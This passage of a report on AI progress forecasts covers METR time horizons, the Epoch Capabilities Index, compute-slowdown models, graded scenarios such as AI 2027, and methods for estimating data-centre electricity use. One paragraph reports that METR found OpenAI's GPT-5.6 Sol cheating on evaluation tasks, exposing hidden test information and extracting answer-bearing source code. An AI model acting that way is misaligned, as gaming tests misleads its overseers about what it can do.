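That outcome is approximate and comes from METR's newest update, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published on 20 November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information in reporting that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, which the table counts as 40 hours. He also gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days). METR's update used a different set of tasks from the one behind the starting value, so the close match could be partly luck.

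### When the test changes

METR's revisions to its tasks changed the trend even though the models stayed the same. In January 2026, METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. The time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The trend became steeper because the earlier values fell and the later ones rose. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days.

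The doubling time for task length since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. This is weak evidence that the trend is stable, because METR reused its old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them.

Costa measured how much the new suite widened the ratios between models' horizons. He fitted a line to the logarithms of the old and new horizons for seven systems measured on both suites, and found a slope of 1.206. A model with twice another's horizon on the old suite would typically have 2.3 times the other's on the new one. Dividing the old doubling times of 165 and 109 days by 1.206 gives 137 and 90 days, very close to METR's new figures. The wider ratios therefore account for nearly all the apparent speed-up between the two versions.

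Costa has only seven systems, and the low end of his 95% interval for the slope, 1.021 to 1.390, would mean almost no stretch. The slope stays between 1.126 and 1.275 when he leaves out any one system, so it doesn't depend on a single outlier. He calculates that reliably detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 systems.

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted curves from becoming extreme. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 may previously have been as high as 15 hours. A forecast of 14.8 hours could therefore have looked nearly perfect in February and 24% too high in March. The January starting values in the table predate the correction. If it lowered Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20%, the 89-day forecast for GPT-6 Astra would be 39 hours instead of 48.

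### Too few long tasks, and models that cheat

METR can measure a model's time horizon accurately only if the model fails a reasonable number of tasks. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed humans on only five of the 31. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under 3 hours to more than 12 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

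Adding longer tasks takes a lot of skilled work. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours, and some attempts would fail.

Cheating also complicates the measurement of task length. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software. In some submissions, the model included code that exposed information about a hidden test suite. On another task, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these runs, so a forecast that uses this value partly reflects METR's scoring policy.

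By September, METR was relying on other evidence. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five hard tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. METR added no models to its public chart between May and the November update.

That update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

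### Is every doubling the same size?

A steady doubling time suggests steady progress only if each doubling of task length is about equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve shared by all the models, and estimated each task's difficulty based on which models solved it.

Task difficulty rose fairly steadily with the time people take to complete a task, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

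Nguyen and Fithian tested their method by repeatedly fitting it to four-fifths of the task families and predicting results on the rest. It did better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest models, so using theirs would hardly change the backtest from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's overall ability on the tasks, without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did, so METR's chart may be a better record of ability than of task length.

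This matters for long extrapolations because the rise in difficulty with task length could flatten or steepen again beyond 30 hours. If it flattened, a small gain in ability would produce a large jump in the horizon, and forecasts based on the old trend would be too low. If it steepened, they would be too high. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth seen so far.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

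The ECI avoids human task times altogether. It uses the method of Ho and colleagues, who link benchmarks through the models that they have in common. If model A and model B took one test, and model B and model C took another, B's scores allow a comparison of A with C. The formula for model m on benchmark b is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The fit finds all the values at once, with one benchmark fixed as the zero point. It uses no dates, so nothing in the method forces capability to rise in a straight line.

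The capability index has risen in roughly a straight line. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. They also found a possible break in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. Their detection method gave false alarms in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, so the break needed other support. METR's task-length horizons began growing faster at about the same time, which provides some.

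Epoch AI publishes the index as the ECI, which uses a different scale from the paper. GPT-4 scores 1.60 in the paper and about 125.8 on the ECI, and GPT-5 scores 2.65 and about 150, so one unit in the paper equals roughly 23 ECI points. The published slopes can be tested against GPT-6 Astra, which reached 167 on the ECI in September 2026, about 13 months after GPT-5.

| Slope | Points per year | Forecast for GPT-6 Astra | Error |
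|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, before April 2024 | 8.1 | 158.7 | −8.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, whole period | 12.7 | 163.6 | −3.4 |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | 15 | 166.1 | −0.9 |
| Ho and colleagues, after April 2024 | 15.9 | 167.0 | 0.0 |

The exact match in the last row is weak evidence of accuracy, because the conversion between scales relies on two models. But both slopes for the recent period did well, and the slope for the whole period was too low, just as with time horizons. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on data up to September 2024, it also slightly underestimated progress over the following year, when companies adopted reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

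OpenAI's frontier gained 16.4 points a year from August 2025 on the company's own version of the index. Epoch AI estimates a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

The errors look smaller than those for time horizons partly because of the scale. Ho and colleagues fitted a conversion between the two measures:

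$$H_{50} = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58} \text{ minutes}$$

By this formula, the 3.4-point miss equals a factor of 1.7 in time horizon, and the 8.3-point miss equals a factor of 3.8. The second error is as large as the one from extending the seven-month doubling trend to Claude Opus 4.6.

The conversion has held up well so far. GPT-6 Astra's index score corresponds to a horizon of about 46 hours, close to the reported horizon of one work week, although Ho and colleagues fitted the formula before any model had reached a horizon of six hours.

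### Benchmark tasks and work inside companies

Accurate forecasts of a benchmark can still mislead people about what work AI can do. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's time horizons and the ECI greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can do. He bases this on data from inside OpenAI and Google.

OpenAI's figures support his claim about the level of the time horizon. In the autumn, its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours, up from 23% in March 2026, and 35% of tasks that would take 4–8 hours, up from 13%. Fitting METR's logistic curve through the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in the autumn. GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's tasks is about 18 times as long as the autumn estimate.

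The growth rate is closer to the benchmark trend, since going from 50 minutes to 2.2 hours means doubling roughly every five months. But at 80% success, the same curves give about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in the autumn. Those values lie far outside the data, but they agree with Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

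OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate as the agents improved. If they delegated harder work, the figures understate progress. The averages also combine very different success rates. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, but in only 25% when writing code to run and serve models.

Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because answers are easy to check automatically. A trend fitted to such tasks can accurately predict the next benchmark score but poorly predict performance on work that is harder to check.

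### If compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to the horizon trend if compute stopped growing so fast. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute. If training compute C and algorithmic efficiency A both rise, the horizon's growth rate is

$$g_H = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A)$$

where each g is a rate of growth in the logarithm, and γ is the percentage gain in the horizon from 1% more effective compute.

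They then assume that algorithms improve only through experiments, and that the compute for experiments is the limit on how many researchers can run. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency grows at r times the rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, then

$$g_H = \gamma\,(1 + r)\,g$$

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon, which doubles the horizon's doubling time. This result also requires γ to stay constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ has been constant, because compute and horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025.

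They checked the idea on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share their algorithms. The horizon rose with compute at about the same rate in both families, over roughly four orders of magnitude, though it levelled off somewhat at the top. They estimated most of these horizons from benchmark scores and don't consider the evidence decisive.

The model's figures for future compute come from OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows around 2028. This slowdown moves the projected date when AI can complete one-month tasks with 50% success from 2029 to 2033. For 80% success, the delay is seven years.

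The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon is shorter and has more doublings left when compute slows. Harder milestones are delayed longer for the same reason. As an illustration, if the doubling time rose from 7 to 21 months, a milestone three doublings away would be delayed by 42 months, and one six doublings away by 84 months.

Data from 2025 and 2026 do not fit the model well. OpenAI's total compute kept growing about fourfold a year through 2025, so under the model the horizon should have kept doubling roughly every seven months. Instead, it doubled about every 112 days between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Fitting the model would have required OpenAI's compute to grow around 13-fold a year. Total compute includes the compute used to serve users, so research compute may have grown at a different rate, but probably not that fast.

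The weakest assumption is probably that only compute limits algorithmic progress. When Whitfill and colleagues included human researchers in the model, halving compute growth still cut horizon growth by about 45%. AI systems that do research could change the result much more, and they state that their model rules out progress driven by AI research labour alone.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that this is already happening. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and was confident that faster compute growth did not cause it.

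Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. The case for acceleration also depends heavily on unreleased models. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged growth. The ECI's steady gain of about 16 points a year fits that reading better than a doubling of speed across the industry.

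Researchers can't determine from public data how time horizons depend on compute. Only seven of the systems in Costa's audit have both a compute estimate and a time horizon. Most of the closed systems lack a compute estimate, and all 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, lack a horizon. METR tested some open-weight models in 2025, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 Thinking, but it used its old task suite, and Costa used horizons from the new one. The seven systems also come from a short period in which compute, algorithms and training methods all changed together, so the effect of compute is hard to isolate.

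The slowdown has not happened yet, so the model's main prediction is untested. Faster growth before the slowdown would shorten the delay, however. A working month is about 167 hours, roughly two doublings beyond GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would complete one-month tasks with 50% success in spring 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown. Claude Mythos had an 80% success horizon of 3.1 hours in spring 2026, and at the same pace models would reach one month at that success rate around the beginning of 2028. A slowdown that year would then mostly delay tasks longer than a month.

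## Detailed predictive scenarios checked against events

Some forecasters write a story of the coming years that gives dates and numbers for many measures at once, whereas extending a trend gives dates for one measure at a time. The best-known example is AI 2027, in which AI automates all coding early in 2027 and far exceeds humans at every cognitive task by about the end of that year. It also gives interim figures for benchmark scores, revenue, company valuations, compute and the effect of AI on research.

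AI 2027 tries to describe a likely course of events, not just a possible one, so we can reasonably check whether the world is following it and how fast.

### Measuring the pace

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, express the answer as a pace multiplier. They take a value observed in reality, find the date on which the scenario reaches that value, and divide scenario time by elapsed time:

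$$m = \frac{s - t_0}{t - t_0}$$

Here t₀ is the scenario's starting date, t is the date of the observation and s is the matching date in the scenario. A multiplier of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving at half the predicted speed.

OpenAI's valuation is a simple example. It was $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. Valuations reached $500 billion in June 2025 in the scenario and in October 2025 in reality. The rise took two months in the scenario and six in reality, so m is 2/6, or 0.33. Because the period is so short, the result can range from 0.28 to 0.49 depending on which days in June and October the grader picks. In comments on the blog Second Thoughts, Lifland gave the team's own figure as 0.44.

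The multiplier treats every error as an error of speed, even when the scenario simply started from the wrong value. Suppose the scenario's starting value is k times too high, and the quantity grows exponentially at rate g in the scenario and g′ in reality. After T years,

$$m = \frac{g'}{g} - \frac{\ln k}{gT}$$

If a quantity doubles every year, and a scenario predicts that growth rate correctly but starts 1.5 times too high, the multiplier is 0.22 after nine months and 0.81 after three years. The scenario appears to become more accurate only because more time has passed.

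### AI 2027's predictions for 2025

Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that quantitative progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

| Measure | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Depends on the curve | 1.04 or 0.66 of the pace |
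| Speed-up of AI software research | Rising from its early-2025 level | Around that level at the end of 2025 |
| Compute | Seven predictions | Mostly on pace |
| Leading company's lead | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise 13 points, from 72% to 85%, by mid-2025, but they rose only 2.5 points. Participants in the AI Digest survey also overestimated progress on this benchmark. Faulty problems in the benchmark may have limited achievable scores to just below 85%.

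*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check, was more generous. It credited Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 82% on SWE-bench Verified in late September and concluded that the scenario's August predictions had come true only weeks late. Commenters objected that the 82% came from running many attempts in parallel and selecting among them. They also objected to the scores on OSWorld, for which AI 2027 had predicted 65%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62%, and an agent built on GPT-5 scored 70% in early October, but both were tested on a revised version of the benchmark. One commenter put the best score on the original version at about 56%. The scores can't easily be adjusted for the revision, because it raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 28% to 36% and lowered that of OpenAI's Operator from 38% to 31%.

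Even a delay of one month is fairly large for a prediction made five months ahead. It gives a multiplier of 5/6, or 0.83.

The time-horizon result has two values because the curve on the graph published with AI 2027 was wrong. The graph was supposed to show a trajectory from the team's April 2025 model that matched the story's speed. METR's 80% horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace shown on the graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a correct central trajectory, chosen from those that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. The second figure is the better test of the model, but 0.66 is the fairer score for the published forecast because readers in 2025 had only the graph.

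The research speed-up received the lowest grade, 17%, mostly because its starting value was too high. AI 2027 was written before METR published its trial in which early-2025 tools slowed experienced programmers down. The authors later lowered their estimate for early 2025, and their estimate for the end of the year was about equal to the scenario's starting value. Kokotajlo said on Second Thoughts that the line had roughly the expected slope but sat lower. The estimates are also educated guesses, since nobody can observe the speed-up directly.

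The largest training run was the possible exception on compute. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, though they were very unsure.

Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the grades by averaging within each category, such as compute, and then across categories. Variants of this method gave 58–66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives higher figures, a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 concern compute, which was mostly on pace. They prefer the category averages because most of their uncertainty is about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of compute, so they don't want compute to dominate the result.

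### The 2026 updates

By spring 2026, revenue was further ahead of the scenario and valuations had roughly caught up with it. In AI 2027, the leading company is worth $1 trillion in April 2026. OpenAI's official valuation was $852 billion, but both OpenAI and Anthropic were valued slightly above $1 trillion on secondary markets, where investors trade existing shares. The valuation multiplier had risen from 0.44 to about 1 within months. Valuations jump when a company raises money, so the grade depends a lot on the date it is calculated.

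In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the overall estimate to 70–90%, with a central figure of 75%. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead also changed what they graded, so the increase doesn't show that progress sped up. They dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which had gone badly, and the late-2025 compute predictions, which had mostly gone well. They also split the research speed-up into public and internal estimates.

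They thought the scenario's early-2026 chapter, about the automation of coding, was very accurate, and its mid-2026 chapter less so. In the mid-2026 chapter, China's government consolidates the country's AI companies and makes acquiring compute a high priority, and the leading US company can keep out organised criminals and disgruntled insiders. They saw little sign of either. The biggest numerical miss was on how important the public considers AI. The survey they had chosen showed no progress, and they now wonder whether they picked the wrong one. The scenario was more accurate on the gap between the best Chinese and American models, which it predicted would be about six months and which was about four on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

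The grading has had little influence on the authors' own forecasts. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had already moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he made his forecast one month earlier to account for the 75% pace.

### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of an OpenAI safety team, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He expected training compute and algorithmic efficiency each to grow about 3.2-fold (half an order of magnitude) a year, and thought it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do an AI researcher's work by 2027.

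Nathan Delisle audited the numbers after one year and found that the evidence roughly supported the predicted pace, according to the summary in *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026). Individual models were up to half an order of magnitude, or a full year's growth, above or below the trend. Total investment and chip production were close to the forecast, but the largest known training clusters had 100,000–150,000 advanced chips when the trend implied about 300,000. The predicted growth rate for compute has held up well by Epoch AI's estimates. Extrapolating from GPT-4 at that rate gives 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP for February 2025, and GPT-4.5 probably used about 2 × 10²⁶.

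Later reviewers agreed that investment had exceeded the essay's projections and that revenue was behind. Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do?*, had Claude check the essay's claims and Gemini criticise the results. Aschenbrenner had predicted annualised revenue of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the highest figure Claude found in March was $60 billion. He expected revenue to double about every six months, which implies roughly $70 billion in March, so $60 billion was not far behind his forecast. But the two-year scorecard calls $60 billion the most generous figure, and cites about $25 billion for OpenAI and $19–20 billion for Anthropic.

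The clearest error was about open models, which Aschenbrenner expected to fade as American companies kept their best algorithms secret. By mid-2026, Chinese open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier, according to the scorecard. One reader replied that this gap still gave closed models a real advantage.

Reviewers can count one clear failure or eight in the same essay, depending on how finely they divide it. Of the scorecard's eight predictions, three are on track, one is wrong, two are open and two are too early to grade. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) counts eight technology and infrastructure predictions that had come true and eight others that had failed. The failures it lists are mostly political, including a voluntary merger of AI companies, trillions of dollars from Congress and a coalition of democracies. The scorecard has only one row for the government's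 role, a formal national AI project by 2027 or 2028, and that deadline has not passed.

Harris counted growing competition between the US and China as a success for Aschenbrenner's forecast, but commenters saw little evidence of the state-backed race it described. A year later, AI 2027 made a similar prediction, which has not come true so far either.

### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. It provides the longest available test of this kind of forecasting.

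*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 predictions for the first three years.

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

In the evaluation, the share of fully correct predictions fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third. The grader spent about an hour on the scoring and relied mostly on intuition, so the exact counts are not very reliable. The printed totals for the last two columns are 8 and 6, but the yearly rows add up to 9 and 7.

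Some of the predictions were still impressively accurate. Kokotajlo predicted that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini Ultra, the largest model up to the end of that year. Extending the 2018 compute trend would have given a figure thousands of times too high. In Collier's interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), the two also count as successes Kokotajlo's predictions of the 2023 revenue boom, the US–China conflict over chips (which he dated two years too late), and systems that work through many steps before answering.

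Kokotajlo wrongly expected new factories to end the chip shortage in 2024. He also expected developers to train agents on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web research instead. His largest miss was the prediction that a flood of AI propaganda would split the internet into separate ideological camps, each with its own technology. He thinks he was probably wrong about this, but notes that the people who could measure the effect of bots don't publish their data. He also underestimated how many people would use chatbots.

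The evaluation found technical predictions more accurate than predictions about society, and Dubach found much the same for *Situational Awareness*. A writer can extend a measured technical trend but has no such record to work from when predicting how a government will react to AI.

### How far to trust the grades

Forecasters who grade their own predictions can choose the rules after seeing the results. Lifland and Kokotajlo don't seem to have used this freedom to raise their numerical scores, since they preferred the lowest of the available averages and graded SWE-bench more harshly than an outsider did. They were more lenient with their qualitative predictions, most of which they judged to be on pace.

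Some of those predictions were already true when they were made. AI 2027's account of how companies train a model to follow a written specification described existing practice, and its authors admit it was an easy prediction. The review of *What 2026 Looks Like* handles this better by scoring each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something with no trend to go on. All the clearly wrong predictions scored at least 3.

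Vaguely worded predictions were harder to grade. AI 2027 described companies updating their models "frequently", and its authors counted this as correct because releases had become more frequent. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog had taken the word to mean daily or weekly retraining on new information, though Kokotajlo replied that the story puts this in 2027. Another reader questioned the verdict that AI's ability to help build bioweapons was on track. The evidence was that OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their risk levels, but both had done so partly as a precaution. A third asked how claims about Agent-1, a model in the story, could be mostly correct when no real model was near Agent-1's time horizon. The two-year scorecard of *Situational Awareness* describes the opposite bias, in which strategic claims tend to be left out because concrete ones are easier to grade, even though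 the strategic ones may matter more.

Even accurate grades for 2025 say little about the dramatic part of AI 2027. A reader on Second Thoughts described the scenario as two stories, one of fairly normal progress until early 2027 and one of a sudden leap. People who reject the second story could have written much of the first. Suppose a believer in the leap would have given an 80% chance to what happened in 2025, and a sceptic 60%. Someone who started with 20% confidence in the leap should then move to only 25%:

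$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.6} = 0.25$$

Lifland expects more telling evidence to appear before the leap, but worries that people will not update on it because it won't be obvious.

### Carrying the multiplier forward

Lifland and Kokotajlo also use the multiplier to estimate when the scenario's later events would really happen, dividing the number of months from April 2025 to each event by the multiplier. In the scenario, AI 2027's takeoff, the period from automated coding to superintelligence, lasts from about month 21 to month 33.

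| Multiplier | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | Spring 2028 | Early 2030 |
| 0.65 | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 0.75 | Summer 2027 | Late 2028 |
| 0.84 | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 |

Using the median of the individual predictions (0.84) instead of the headline figure (0.65) makes the takeoff end about a year earlier, even though the evidence is the same.

The calculation also assumes that the delay keeps growing in proportion to time, which is right if the scenario's growth rates were too high. If its starting values were too high, as with the research speed-up, reality stays a fixed number of months behind, and dividing by 0.65 exaggerates the later delays. Slower growth in compute and staff would make those delays longer. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect both, and after allowing for them they put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

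The takeoff is the hardest part of the scenario to rescale, because nobody can yet measure how much AI will speed up its own development. If automated coding arrived a year late, the next stage could go faster than the scenario describes or much more slowly.

### Why detail makes a story less likely

A whole story is true only if all its parts are, so its probability is a product:

$$P(A_1, \dots, A_n) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1) \cdots P(A_n \mid A_1, \dots, A_{n-1})$$

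A scenario's probability is the product of the probabilities of its details, each given the ones before, so adding a detail can only lower it or leave it unchanged. Twenty details that are each 90% likely in this sense make a story with a 12% chance. In Filan's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the specific goals that AI develops in the scenario, and by that estimate the full story can't be more likely than that.

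A scenario that follows the most likely event at every step can leave out surprises that are likely to happen at some point. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month of something very strange happening. A scenario built from monthly best guesses would include no such event, even though the chance of at least one over the 33 months to the end of 2027 is 63%. Lifland thinks AI 2027 probably has too few surprises.

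A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* argued that timing suffers in a similar way, because a step can run very late but can't take less than zero time. Suppose a scenario has five steps, each with a 60% chance of taking three months and a 40% chance of taking nine. The most likely durations add up to 15 months, but the chance of that total is only 8%. The most likely total is 27 months. AI 2027's date did not come from such a sum, and Lifland says 2027 was close to most of the authors' single most likely year. It was still earlier than their medians.

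The authors accept that the complete story is unlikely to come true, but they defend the detail for other reasons. Kokotajlo told Collier that writing out each step can show him that a possibility he had dismissed makes sense, or that one he believed in has holes he can't fix. Writing the steps out also raised questions he would not otherwise have asked, such as how chatbots would come to describe themselves. He sees scenarios as a complement to ordinary probability forecasts. Lifland adds that a concrete story gives critics specific claims to dispute and reaches people who would not read an abstract argument. Readers find such a story more real, although each added detail lowers the probability that all of it will happen.

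The team tried to write a good ending in which the world slowed AI development for long enough to make it safe, but could not find political assumptions that seemed realistic. The good ending it published instead depends on a pause of a few months and some luck.

Detail also made AI 2027 hard to revise. The team could change compute figures late without changing the plot, but moving the takeoff to 2028 or 2029 would have meant rewriting much of the story. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began and had moved later by publication, but the scenario's takeoff stayed in 2027.

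## Estimates and projections of data-centre electricity use

Forecasters of data-centre electricity use can check their forecasts only against estimates, whereas scenario writers can look up a company's revenue. The estimates often come from the same model as the forecast, so a mistake in the model can affect both. The record starts in 1999 and includes overestimates and underestimates.

### Counting equipment or scaling a total

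In a bottom-up estimate, researchers add up the equipment. They buy data on how many servers manufacturers ship each year and subtract those that operators have probably retired, which gives the number in use. They multiply that number by a server's average power and the 8,760 hours in a year, and do the same for storage and networking equipment. Finally, they multiply by power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a facility's total electricity use divided by the use of its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.5 means that cooling and power supply add 50%. The total is

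$$E = \text{PUE} \times 8{,}760 \times \sum_i N_i P_i$$

where N is the number of devices of each type and P is their average power. For an AI server,

$$P = u\,P_{\text{op}} + (1-u)\,P_{\text{idle}}$$

Here u is utilisation, the server's average workload as a share of its maximum, and the two powers are what the server draws when working and when idle.

In a top-down estimate, analysts start from a total for a whole country or industry. To forecast, they usually take an old total and scale it by growth in data traffic, users or spending, with an allowance for efficiency:

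$$E_t = E_0\left(\frac{1+g}{1+e}\right)^t$$

where g is the yearly growth in demand for computing and e is the yearly gain in efficiency. Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, call this method extrapolation and reserve "top-down" for estimates based on measured totals, such as a telecoms operator's metered consumption. They work at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), which has produced the main US estimates, and they class a much-cited 2015 projection by Andrae and Edler as an extrapolation.

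Extrapolations are easy to make but very sensitive to the assumed rate of efficiency gains. Koomey and Masanet report in *Understanding AI Energy Use* that computations per kilowatt-hour have doubled about every 2.6 years since 2000, or grown 31% a year. If data centres used 60 TWh a year and demand for computing grew tenfold in ten years, they would use 42 TWh a year at the end of the decade at that rate of efficiency gains. They would use 97 TWh with gains of 20% a year and 600 TWh with no gains.

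Estimates of demand growth can be just as wrong. *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Koomey, 2026) reports that in the early Internet years, people commonly claimed that data traffic doubled every 100 days, when it actually doubled every year. Doubling every 100 days would mean growing almost 13-fold a year.

Bottom-up projections are more reliable for the years covered by existing orders. Smith (2025), in slides on the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, said that chip orders and construction sites can support a forecast three or four years ahead, with longer forecasts much more speculative. The laboratory's June 2026 update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), puts the horizon for product orders at only six months to two years. Beyond that, a bottom-up projection relies on market analysts' sales forecasts, so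 it is partly an extrapolation too.

### A worked example

The following example estimates the electricity use of one million AI servers in 2030. Each has a rated power of 6 kW, the maximum in the manufacturer's specifications, and draws 75% of that when working. These figures are only illustrative. The other inputs come from Smith and colleagues' main case, in which idle servers draw 20% of rated power and AI facilities have a PUE of about 1.14. Training takes about a fifth of the power and has 80% utilisation, while inference has 20%, so average utilisation is 32%.

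Average power is therefore

$$0.32 \times 4.5 + 0.68 \times 1.2 \approx 2.26 \text{ kW}$$

and the yearly total is

$$1.14 \times 8{,}760 \times 10^6 \times 2.26 \text{ kWh} \approx 22.5 \text{ TWh}$$

The next table changes the inputs.

| Change | Average power per server | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.26 kW | 22.5 TWh | |
| 15% fewer servers | 2.26 kW | 19.2 TWh | −15% |
| Idle power at 30% of rated power | 2.66 kW | 26.6 TWh | +18% |
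| Inference utilisation at 30% | 2.52 kW | 25.2 TWh | +12% |
| Higher idle power and inference utilisation | 2.88 kW | 28.8 TWh | +28% |
| PUE of 1.20 | 2.26 kW | 23.7 TWh | +5% |
| Every server always at rated power | 6.00 kW | 59.9 TWh | +166% |

Multiplying the number of servers by the power on the specification sheet causes the largest error, making the total 2.7 times too high. Among the more realistic changes, changing idle power has the largest effect, because servers that mostly answer users' requests are idle much of the time.

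Smith and colleagues get a similar result for the whole United States. In their model, raising both idle power and inference utilisation increases the average power of AI servers by about 28% and total data-centre electricity use in 2030 by 20.6%. Accelerators are the specialised chips, such as graphics processors (GPUs), that do most AI computation. Cutting accelerator shipments by 15% lowers total electricity use in 2030 by 10.8%, and shortening the servers' average life from five years to four lowers it by 9.1%.

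The ranking depends on how far the researchers vary each input. They varied shipments by only 15%, although market analysts had recently cut some forecasts of 2030 accelerator shipments by up to half. Part of that cut reflects a move to fewer but more powerful chips, so it does not imply that electricity use would halve. Still, the number of servers probably matters most over several years. Smith and colleagues count 4.2 million accelerated servers in the US in 2024 and project almost 19 million AI servers in 2030, a far larger change than any plausible error in idle power or cooling.

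### The record since 1999

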